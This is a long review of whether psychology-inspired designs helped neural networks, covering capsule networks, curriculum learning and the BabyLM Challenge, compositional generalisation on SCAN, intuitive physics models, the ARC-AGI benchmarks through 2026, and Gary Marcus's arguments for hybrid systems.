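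The first results looked good. Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on ordinary handwritten digits until each reached about 99.2% accuracy, then tested them on digits that had been turned, stretched and slanted. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%, although the convolutional network had more than twice as many parameters. A second version by Hinton's group used a different routing algorithm, and according to *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) it generalised well to new viewpoints.

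*Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) tested whether routing helps capsule networks by comparing five published routing algorithms with two crude replacements. One replacement gave every connection the same strength, and the other drew the strengths at random between 0.8 and 1.2. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the original capsule network scored 88.4% with three rounds of routing and 86.5% with ten, compared with 90.9% with equal strengths and 91.1% with random ones. Only one of the five algorithms beat both replacements, by about 0.15 points, much less than the variation between runs. None of the five did better than the replacements on photographs of toys from many angles, the kind of test for which Hinton's group had designed capsules.

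Paik and colleagues also trained networks with routing and switched it off for the test. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. Routing mostly pushed the connection strengths towards extremes without changing the network's answer. One weakness of the study is that the capsules took their input from a 34-layer ResNet, which may already have done most of the recognition.

In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) re-examined the original capsule network, the distorted digits, and the convolutional network it had outperformed. The convolutional network lacked global average pooling, a common final step that averages each feature map over the whole image. They built a simple network with global average pooling and the same convolutional layers as the capsule network.

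| Network | Parameters | Ordinary digits | Distorted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional rival | 35.4 million | 99.22% | 66% |
| Capsule network | 13.5 million | 99.23% | 79% |
| Capsule network, no routing | 13.5 million | 99.22% | 81.81% |
| Capsule network, no routing, shared matrices | 7.5 million | 99.23% | 93.21% |
| Convolutional network with global average pooling | 5.3 million | 99.22% | 94.11% |

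Removing routing made the capsule network slightly more robust, and making all positions share their matrices made it much more robust. Gu and colleagues point out that these two changes together amount to global average pooling. The changes therefore made the capsule network more like a convolutional network with pooling, the operation Hinton wanted to replace.

On pairs of overlapping digits, routing raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.3%, which Gu and colleagues attribute to extra modelling capacity. Global average pooling is harmful here because it mixes the two digits together, and their simple network did much worse than the capsule network. A different convolutional network, with fully connected final layers and larger patches, beat the capsule network by 97.11% to 95.18%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no single convolutional network won every test. One fair objection is that the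 capsule network was compared with a different network each time, but both were ordinary designs without any part-whole machinery.

Capsules were also hard to scale up. *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* lists several attempts to reduce the computation that routing needs. *Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* (2019) explains that dynamic routing makes the training signal fade as it passes back through several capsule layers, so engineers cannot simply stack more of them. In 2021 Hinton proposed a successor, GLOM, which drops routing and represents wholes through agreement between neighbouring image patches, but he presented it as an idea, not a working system.

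The case for capsule networks rested on the psychology of perception, but they brought no lasting gain. Their lead in 2017 was over a weak baseline, and properly designed convolutional networks overtook them. Hinton's cube is still evidence about how people represent shapes, and the experiments on routing tested only one way of building that into a machine.

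## Teaching networks the way children learn, 1993 to 2026

Convolution and capsules are based on how a mature brain or mind handles images. Researchers have also drawn on how children learn, changing how a network trains rather than how its units connect. Children master short sentences before long ones, and their memory grows while they learn. If either fact helps explain why they learn language so well, a network trained the same way should learn better.

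### Starting small

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, tested this idea on grammar. Children hear plenty of correct sentences but few reliable corrections. In 1967 E. Mark Gold had proved that, under certain assumptions, no learner can be sure of working out a language as complex as English from correct sentences alone. Many linguists inferred that children are born knowing part of the grammar. Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993) suggested that growing up might also help them learn it.

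Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network, whose only memory was its previous state, to predict the next word of a sentence. The sentences came from an artificial grammar in which verbs had to agree with their subjects, some verbs needed an object and others could not take one, and nouns could have relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". The codes that represented the words did not indicate their meaning or part of speech.

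When the network trained on the full mixture from the start, it failed even on its training sentences. It might correctly match "boys" with "see" across a relative clause but wrongly match the closer pair "girl" and "chase", as in "the boys who the girl chase see the dog". Elman then divided training into five stages of 10,000 sentences each. The first stage had only simple sentences, the next three had 25%, 50% and 75% complex ones, and the last had only complex ones. After five passes through each stage, the network's predictions came close to the true probabilities of the next word, with a similarity of 0.852 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The network also handled sentences that were not in its training data.

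Elman pointed out that children hear adult grammar from the beginning, rather than simple sentences first, while their memory and attention span grow. So he ran a second experiment that used the full mixture of sentences throughout. He wiped the network's memory after every third or fourth word, lengthened the interval in stages, and finally stopped wiping it. The first stage needed 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the network ended up just as good. With a short memory, it could learn only from simple sentences and fragments, because longer sentences were effectively noise to it. It learned to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural, and the later stages built on that.

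Elman also explained why starting small sometimes hurts. A network learning "exclusive or" must output 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the trainer withholds the case in which both inputs are 1, the other three cases fit plain "or", and the network learns that instead. It typically cannot recover when the trainer adds the missing case, because it keeps no record of past examples and changes its weights only in small steps. Whether starting small helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the early examples teach the right distinctions or suggest a wrong rule.

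Douglas Rohde and David Plaut of Carnegie Mellon could not reproduce the benefit Elman had found in starting with simple sentences or a limited memory. *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997) reported that networks like Elman's could learn such artificial languages without simplified sentences at the start. *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999) made the language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, so that meaning also gave clues to the next word. The more English-like the language, the more it hurt the networks' learning to start with simple sentences or a limited memory. Rohde and Plaut thought that Elman's network had probably failed on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences because its initial weights were too small for it to learn well.

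The verdict on starting small is "No lasting gain". The idea is based on developmental psychology, but its advantage disappeared when other researchers chose better settings for the ordinary training method. The network results do not settle whether a small memory helps children, and experiments in which people learn artificial languages have given mixed results.

### Easy examples first

In 2009 Yoshua Bengio, Jérôme Louradour, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston extended Elman's idea to machine learning in general and called it curriculum learning. They trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, beginning with regular shapes such as squares and circles. It made fewer errors than a network that trained on the harder shapes throughout, even when the other network also saw the easy images mixed in with the hard ones. A language model that began with common words and added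 rarer ones also predicted text slightly better. Bengio and colleagues compared this to schooling, but they also gave a mathematical reason. Easy examples present a smoother version of the problem, and solving it gives the network a good starting point for the full one.

Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur tested the idea on a far larger scale in *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), training more than 25,000 image classifiers. They scored every training image for difficulty, started each network on part of the data and gradually added more. Some networks got the easiest images first, some the hardest, and some a random selection. The random order was a control that earlier work had mostly lacked, since it kept the growing training set but ignored difficulty. On standard image sets with the usual training time, random order did as well as the other two or better, and all three were at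 most slightly better than ordinary training.

Wu and colleagues found that showing easy examples first helped when they cut the training time sharply and when many of the images had wrong labels. Showing hard examples first helped in neither case. A network with little training time gains most from examples it can learn quickly. Mislabelled images tend to score as difficult, so an easy-first order postpones them, a benefit that has more to do with filtering bad data than with how children learn.

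### A contest with a child's budget of words

These experiments used artificial sentences and photographs. The closest thing to a fair contest on real language is the BabyLM Challenge, which a group of linguists and computer scientists has run every year since 2023. Teams train language models on at most 100 million words, and the organisers score them all on the same tests. Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model from 2022, trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard (BabyLM, 2026).

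In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) base the limit of 100 million words on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, which they round up. A smaller track allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. The organisers supply a collection of text, more than half of it transcribed or scripted speech. One test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Another, GLUE, covers tasks such as recognising paraphrases, for which each model gets some extra training.

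In *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) named curriculum learning in advance as an approach to explore, so the contest tested a real prediction. The test was imperfect because in its first two years the contest fixed the amount of text but not the tuning or the computing time.

In 2023, 31 teams submitted 162 models to the BabyLM Challenge. Curriculum learning was the most popular approach, tried by 13 teams. They ordered sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how poorly another model predicted them, and some enlarged the vocabulary gradually. Most of these curricula brought no consistent improvement. A few teams also built in linguistic ideas, such as a network designed to favour tree-shaped sentence structure.

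Richard Diehl Martinez and colleagues at the University of Cambridge ran the most thorough test of curricula and won a prize for a compelling negative result. With their system, CLIMB, they tried three infant-inspired curricula: a growing vocabulary, a change in the order of the texts, and an easier task of predicting the type of word instead of the word itself. None consistently beat their own model without a curriculum. But the researchers improved substantially on the organisers' baselines by carefully choosing the network and its settings.

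ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel of the University of Oslo, won both text tracks. In the 100-million-word track it scored 0.74 overall, against 0.60 for the best baseline and 0.71 for Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters that had trained on about two trillion words. ELC-BERT started from an existing design that combined several improvements engineers had made to the transformer, and changed it so that each layer receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. None of this came from research on children. ELC-BERT also made more than 450 passes over its 100 million words, and more than 2,000 over the 10 million words in the smaller track, while the baselines made 20, so its lead over them could have come from the design, the extra training or both.

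A third track allowed data other than language, and Contextualizer won it with a score of 0.73. Of the systems that placed in the top three of any track, it was the only one the organisers listed under curriculum learning. But it reshuffled its sources on every pass, so they did not follow a planned order. Its main technique was to join pieces of text from different places into new training examples, which worked better than training on the original examples 40 times.

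### More editions and a cap on repetition

Michael Hu and colleagues report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) that the 2024 challenge received 31 papers and 64 models. Charpentier and Samuel won both text tracks again, with GPT-BERT. It combines the training objectives of two well-known families of language model, sometimes predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides and sometimes predicting the next word from those before it. The motive for this design was again engineering.

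Hu and colleagues also estimated that entries with built-in linguistic assumptions scored 7.3 points lower and entries with a curriculum scored 3.6 points lower, though the curriculum difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Entries that used more computation tended to score higher. Curricula had not become a winning strategy in the second year, but these results do not show that a curriculum harms a model, because teams chose their own methods and the strongest engineers may have preferred other ones.

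The organisers then limited repetition. From 2025 they capped the total words a model could train on, including repeats, at ten times its word allowance. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, argue that hundreds of repeats are implausible for a child and favour well-funded laboratories. The organisers did not limit computation, partly because entries probably use no more of it than a child's brain does.

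*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models from 15 groups. Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit as a baseline. They gave separate prizes for language tasks and for "human-likeness", which is how well a model matches people on measures such as reading times, the age at which they learn words, and how they inflect invented words.

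| Track in 2025 | Best entry on language tasks | Best baseline | Best prize entry on human-likeness | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | Simple Diffusion, 58.4 | 63.0 | CLASS-IT, 20.4 | 26.5 |
| 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay, 58.3 | 57.3 | MoEP, 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Text and images | BitMar, 49.0 (only entry) | 55.8 | BitMar, −9.3 (only entry) | 7.6 |
| Interaction with a teacher | BLM, 54.4 | 54.1 | BLM, 20.8 | 20.4 |

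Each text track had seven baseline scores. Using the highest slightly overstates the baselines' performance, but neither winner of the 100-million-word track came close to it. In the smaller track, AMLM-Hard-Decay chooses which words to hide based on how hard they are for the model to predict, and MoEP divides the work among specialised sub-networks. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that changes to the architecture or training objective worked best, and that better data preparation and tuning also helped. With repetition limited, total computation was no longer strongly related to scores in the text tracks.

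One part of the GPT-BERT baseline's training looks a lot like Elman's second experiment. The model trains on stretches of 128 word-pieces for the first 60% of its steps, then 256, then 512, so its context grows as it learns. Charpentier and colleagues list this among the training settings without mentioning children, and they do not test what it contributes. Shorter stretches also take less computation, which is enough reason for an engineer to start with them. The training also hides 30% of the words at first and 15% at the end, which should make that part of the task harder early on.

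The contest's text collection also reflects an assumption that child-oriented text helps models learn. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), the organisers raised the share of such text from 39% in 2023 to 70% in 2024. An earlier study by Philip Huebner and colleagues had found that models learned grammar better from speech to children than from the same amount of adult text. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in English, French and German, with two training objectives and three sets of grammar tests. The benefit was inconsistent, and models trained on Wikipedia usually did better.

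For 2026 the organisers added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and some entries still used curricula. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, a 2026 entry to the 100-million-word track, compares an 18-layer model with and without a curriculum. The curriculum slightly lowered accuracy on BLiMP but raised it by 8.5 points on a supplement that tests questions and dialogue. Such a comparison could support a child-inspired method, though this one covers only one model and one test. Other gains came from engineering. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), which uses fewer parameters but more computation, had an overall score of 35.4 with 12 million parameters in July, against 37.4 for a baseline with 124 million.

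*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese that drew 28 models. The leading entries included one that used a curriculum and one that its builders aligned with brain data, but a high rank alone does not show that either feature was responsible.

### Sight, action and conversation

Children do not learn language from text, so a training set limited to 100 million written words may leave out most of what makes them efficient learners. They handle objects, hear adults name what they are looking at, and get answers when they speak. They may also be born with expectations about how objects behave. Yann LeCun argued in 2024 that a four-year-old's optic nerves have carried about 10¹⁵ bytes over some 16,000 waking hours, around 50 times the text used to train the largest language models. On this view, a text-only model may fail to learn like a child because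 it lacks the data a child gets.

The case for teaching networks language through sight is stronger for word meanings than for grammar. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head and the speech the child heard. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. But Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman showed in the 1980s that blind children acquire language with little delay, so sight cannot be essential for learning grammar.

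BabyLM entries that use images have done poorly. In 2023 a few teams added pictures, sound or music, with marginal gains at best. In 2024 no entry that used images beat the baselines, and in 2025 the only one scored 26.7 on the vision tests, against 49.7 for a baseline. Papers at the accompanying First BabyLM Workshop in 2025 reported better results. Ganescu and colleagues beat the baselines with a model that adjusts, word by word, how much it relies on the picture. Another paper also beat earlier baselines, but its models with images still did worse than text-only models on purely linguistic tests.

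None of this is a very close test of how children learn. Half the words in the image track were captions for photographs, whereas a child sees a continuous scene and can act on it. Ganescu and colleagues add that the ready-made image features the organisers supplied may have limited the models.

The interaction track came closer to conversation. In the winning system, BLM, a small model continued a story, a Llama model acting as teacher scored the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity, and the small model learned from the score as a reward. BLM averaged 37.6 over both kinds of test, against 37.3 for the organisers' interactive baseline and 43.5 for the best text-only baseline. Because the teacher had trained on an enormous amount of text, even a clear gain might have come from its knowledge rather than from the exchange. Choshen and colleagues ended both tracks in 2026 because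 they lacked entries and their results had not beaten simpler methods, though teams may still use images or a teacher in the text tracks.

The verdict on sight and conversation is "Not separated". The contest's versions of them did not help, but those versions were too unlike a child's experience to count against the general claim. Nobody has tested action.

### The success rate of child-inspired entries

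Curriculum learning, which trains a network on easy examples before hard ones, draws on psychology and everyday experience of teaching. As a general method it has shown no lasting gain. Random order matched it in the large image tests, and few of the contest's curricula beat ordinary training. It remains useful when training time is short or the data are noisy.

In 2023, the only year with a full count, one of the 13 teams that used curriculum learning finished in the top three of any track. Its system, Contextualizer, probably improved because of its new training examples. Eight different systems won a main prize from 2023 to 2025. Only BLM was clearly motivated by how children learn, and it beat its baseline by 0.3 points. The count would rise to three if it included Contextualizer and CLASS-IT, a system trained on conversations and lectures.

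These rates are based on how entries ranked, which depends on a team's skill as well as its idea, so an expert team with a dull idea can beat an inexperienced team with a good one. Charpentier and Samuel's skill accounts for much of the record, since their systems won every text track for two years and then became the baseline. The organisers also assigned the labels, and many entries combined several methods. Until 2026 the main contest was only in English. The comparisons that teams ran within their own systems are better evidence, and the results of CLIMB's, the most careful of them, agreed with the rankings.

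## Abilities that cognitive scientists said machines would need, 2015 to 2026

Curriculum learning copies the order in which children learn. In the 2010s some cognitive scientists argued that engineers should look instead at what children can already do, and predicted that machines would keep failing at certain tasks until they had the same abilities. Such a prediction can be right about the failures but wrong about what would fix them, so the two parts need to be checked separately.

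### The list of ingredients

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known list of these abilities. A journal published the paper in 2017 with replies from other researchers. Some of the list comes from studies of infants, who expect objects to persist and to be solid (intuitive physics) and treat other people as having goals and beliefs (intuitive psychology). The rest concerns how people learn. They build causal models that explain events as well as predict them, combine familiar parts into new ideas (compositionality), and learn to learn, so that each new task takes less practice than the last.

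One of the paper's two test cases was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, practised for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for two hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the gamer after at most 20 minutes of practice. A reviewer objected that people bring years of experience to a new game, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed that people never start from scratch and said their point was that machines should not have to either.

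Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) replied in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*. They accepted the whole list of abilities and disputed only where the abilities should come from. Lake's team had called itself agnostic about whether they are learned or innate, but its own programs contained a lot of hand-written knowledge. The DeepMind group pointed out that a programmer can write down physics because physicists have already worked it out, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of conversation or Japanese cooking. They preferred systems that learn their own models of the world, with at most some very general built-in assumptions, such as those of a convolutional network. They answered the complaint that networks need a lot of pretraining by saying that a hand-built model depends on its designer's "own 'pretraining'".

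Machines may therefore need an ability that nobody has to build in. Later work on Atari games bears on both claims. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it. After two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on about half of 26 games. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues did about as well with an agent that does not plan, mainly by using a larger network and better training settings. Both agents still scored below the human on Frostbite. DQN's need for so much data was a real weakness, but planning with a model was only one way to reduce it.

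### Characters

The other test case was handwriting. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a program that learns a new letter from one picture, and tested it on Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. The program represents a letter as instructions for drawing it, which specify the strokes, the smaller movements within each stroke and where the strokes join. It learns from 30 alphabets which movements and joins are common. In the test, it was given one drawing of each of 20 letters from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to match a new drawing to one of them.

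The program was wrong 3.3% of the time, people 4.5% and a convolutional network 13.5%. The comparison with the network was less fair, because the program learned from recordings of pen movements and the network only from pictures. The program's error rate rose to 14.0% when the researchers removed compositionality, so that it no longer built letters from reusable parts, and to 11.0% when they disrupted what it had learned from earlier alphabets.

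Two years later Pranav Shyam and colleagues got the error down to 1.5% with a network that looks back and forth between two pictures and has no built-in information about pens, but it had trained on more characters. In 2019 Lake's team reported that a popular newer type of network still got 13.7% wrong when it had only the original 30 alphabets. The verdict on the drawing program is "Confirmed", and the claim rests on psychology, since taking out either borrowed mechanism removed most of the program's advantage. As with convolution, the advantage holds when examples are scarce. The broader forecast, that machines would need such recipes to recognise a letter from one example, was wrong.

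### Commands

In 2018 Lake and Marco Baroni tested compositionality in language with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands that a network must translate into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. When they divided the commands at random into training and test sets, recurrent networks got more than 99% of the test commands right. Then they trained the networks on "jump" only by itself, but on the other verbs in every kind of command, such as "walk twice" and "look around left". A person who knows "walk twice" and "jump" understands "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. In another test, networks trained on commands needing up to 22 actions got at most about 21% right on commands needing more.

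Four years later, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google solved the length test with a large language model and a method called least-to-most prompting. The model splits a long command into shorter ones and translates them in order, with the earlier translations in view. With 14 worked examples, it got 99.7% right, but it got about 16% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, so most of the gain came from the splitting. An older model from the same family reached only about 61% with the same method, so the strength of the model mattered too.

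Neural networks did fail on SCAN, and the method that later succeeded does use compositionality. But the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a handful of examples of how to split a command, and did not change the network's design. The model had also been trained on an enormous amount of text, possibly including SCAN itself. Specialised networks with symbolic parts had already solved SCAN, but they needed thousands of training examples.

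Poor tuning explains some of the low scores on similar tests. In 2021 Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber raised an ordinary transformer's accuracy from 35% to 81% on COGS, a test of how networks handle new combinations of words and phrases. They did this by changing settings that earlier researchers had copied from machine translation.

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Nature* in 2023, using a standard transformer but changing its training. Each exercise gave words new meanings, which the network had to work out from a few examples before carrying out new instructions. Memorising meanings was therefore useless, and the network had to learn how to infer them from examples. Its error rate was then below 1% on SCAN's test with the new verb, which the same kind of network had failed after ordinary training. It still got every command wrong on the length test.

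This result is good evidence that networks can learn compositionality without special machinery. It is weaker evidence that learning to learn is what helped, since exercises that shuffle word meanings also give the network more varied data. Jacob Andreas had already cut errors on parts of SCAN by as much as 87% without learning to learn, by swapping phrases between training sentences. The verdict on the 2023 training method is therefore "Not separated".

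### Intuitive physics, with and without objects

Psychologists find out what infants expect by showing them impossible events. A baby who sees a toy vanish behind a screen looks longer than one who sees it reappear, and researchers take the longer look as a sign of surprise. AI researchers adapted the test by showing a network two nearly identical videos, one of them impossible, and checking whether its predictions are less accurate for the impossible one.

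In 2022 Luis Piloto, Ari Weinstein, Peter Battaglia and Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind published PLATO, a system based on another idea from developmental psychology, that infants divide the world into objects. One part of PLATO turns each object in a scene into its own short code, and another predicts how each code will change, given what the other objects have done. PLATO trained on computer-generated videos of falling and rolling shapes. On all five concepts tested, including solidity and the persistence of hidden objects, its prediction errors were larger for physically impossible events, as expected. About 28 hours of video were enough to produce this effect.

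The control versions learned from the same videos but described the whole scene with one code, and they did not show reliable surprise across the concepts. So within this experiment, separate codes for objects produced the gain. However, the researchers gave PLATO outlines marking which pixels belonged to which object, and finding those outlines in real video is a hard part of the problem.

Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta, among them the psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux, then tested V-JEPA, a video network without an object module. V-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. It predicts abstract features it has learned, so it need not get every pixel right. In 2025 the team reported that V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on IntPhys, a benchmark that Dupoux had helped design. Guessing would give 50%. On two other benchmarks it scored 66% and 62%.

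Untrained copies of V-JEPA performed near chance, as did a network that predicts pixels and two large language models that can watch video. A version of V-JEPA trained on only a week's worth of video still beat chance. These results suggest that V-JEPA's ability comes from predicting learned features. V-JEPA was weaker where objects interact, for example in collisions. On IntPhys 2, a harder test that Meta released later in 2025, most models of that time scored near 50%, while people made hardly any mistakes.

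The results refute the strong claim that a network must have a built-in notion of objects before it can learn any intuitive physics. They don't show whether building one in would help, because PLATO and V-JEPA were trained on different videos and evaluated on different tests. V-JEPA's videos also had far more visual detail than PLATO's simple animated scenes. The verdict on built-in objects is "Not separated", and the claim is based on developmental psychology.

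### Abstract puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a broader test in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that a high score on a task says little about intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it enough data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each gives a few examples of an input and its output, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new input. The puzzles are supposed to need no knowledge beyond what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, goals, number and geometry that infants seem to have.

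One puzzle from the public set shows green outlines on a black background. This is a small version of it, with G for green, Y for yellow and a dot for black:

```
Input               Output
. G G G . G G G     . G G G . G G G
. G . G . G . .     . G Y G . G . .
. G G G . G G G     . G G G . G G G
```

The rule is to fill closed shapes with yellow. The shape on the right has a gap, so it stays empty. The puzzle has no description of shapes, insides or gaps, and a solver without those concepts sees only coloured squares that change for no apparent reason.

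Chollet doubted that bigger networks trained on more data would solve ARC, and suggested searching through short programs built from core-knowledge operations. The first contest, in 2020, seemed to support his view. The winner searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, while language models of the time solved almost none. Four years later, OpenAI's GPT-4o still solved only about 5%.

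In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation per puzzle. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The model had no special grid operations, although it had seen many of ARC's public puzzles in training. Chollet was right that existing language models could not solve these puzzles and that making them bigger would not fix this. But o3 succeeded through a different kind of training and a lot of computation while answering, without the core-knowledge language he had suggested.

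ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a harder version in 2025 and a third in March 2026. The third, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The score compares the number of moves a system needs with the number people need. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

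The last column of the table comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists scores up to November 2026, and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the 2026 contest. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware.

| Version | Early result | Best contest entry | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, 2020 contest | 53.5%, 2024 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | About 3%, o3 | 91.25%, 2026 | 95.8% |
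| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Under 1%, all leading models | 72.56%, 2026 | 81.2% on the standard setup, 100% with the model maker's own |

### How the puzzles fell

The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, credits that year's progress to refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution to one puzzle, checks it against the examples, and uses the errors to improve it. Many loops write and revise programs, much as Chollet suggested, but others adjust the weights of a network, sometimes a very small recursive one. The report also concluded that the reasoning of leading models was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they reasoned well only about what their training covered, but this conclusion held for less than a year.

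In 2026 four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard. In this entry, several copies of an open language model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. Much of the work went into compressing a 176-billion-parameter model to run on four modest graphics cards. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

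One entrant did start from cognitive science. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network, based on the three principles in the title and a theory of consciousness called Global Workspace Theory. It searches for the shortest program that describes a puzzle, guided by detectors for core-knowledge patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025 with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That is impressive for the computation involved and suggests that the two kinds of system solve different puzzles, but it is about a third of what language models that write programs achieved in the same year.

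Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best score went from under 1% in March to 7.78% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Anthropic's model on July 24. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the second setup the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

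GPT-6 Astra kept notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do, using a compact algebraic shorthand for the game. The notes look like the causal model-building that Lake and colleagues included in their 2017 list of abilities machines would need. The model made up the shorthand itself, as Botvinick and colleagues had hoped. No experiment tested the model without the shorthand, so there is no proof that it caused the high scores.

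The verdict on ARC's remedy, a built-in language of core knowledge, is "No lasting gain". Although it won the first contest, general models later overtook it by a wide margin. ARC did succeed as a test, because a psychological account of what infants know led Chollet to design puzzles that exposed a real weakness in AI systems for five years.

### Gary Marcus and hybrid systems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples and that reliable AI also needs symbols, meaning explicit rules and variables that a program can manipulate as in algebra. In 2020 he called for hybrid systems built around cognitive models, which explicitly represent things in the world and how they relate.

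Marcus also published lists of questions that language models got wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* points out that later models soon answered most of them correctly. Marcus accepted that newer systems were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think they had acquired the cognitive models they lacked. His reply has some logic, because a system can improve on the examples even if the cause of the errors remains. It also makes his forecast hard to test, because no list of corrected errors could count against it.

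Marcus's forecasts about scaling were more specific. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence. In *Not on the Best Path*, he told Hoffmann that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". If "pure scaling" means only larger networks and more text, the ARC results partly support him, because GPT-4o did badly and scores later jumped with a new kind of training and more test-time compute. As a forecast about language models in general, it has failed, because ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from about 3% to over 95% within two years, with language models at the centre of every leading system.

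In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus presented the new models as evidence for his view. He argued that systems that write code, run it and search are hybrids of neural networks and symbols, and that the companies had adopted his proposal without admitting it. When asked why he treated the use of such tools as a failure, he replied that he did not and that he welcomed the trend.

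Critics replied that he had replaced a strong claim, that language models are the wrong approach, with the weak one that they benefit from a code interpreter. They added that engineers had seen the value of code early on, and that OpenAI had publicly launched a code-writing model in 2021. The weak claim isn't new, since he said in a 2018 paper that deep learning should be kept as one tool among many, but the critics are right that it is weak. In his proposals, people supply much of the symbolic knowledge, whereas in the new systems a network writes the program itself.

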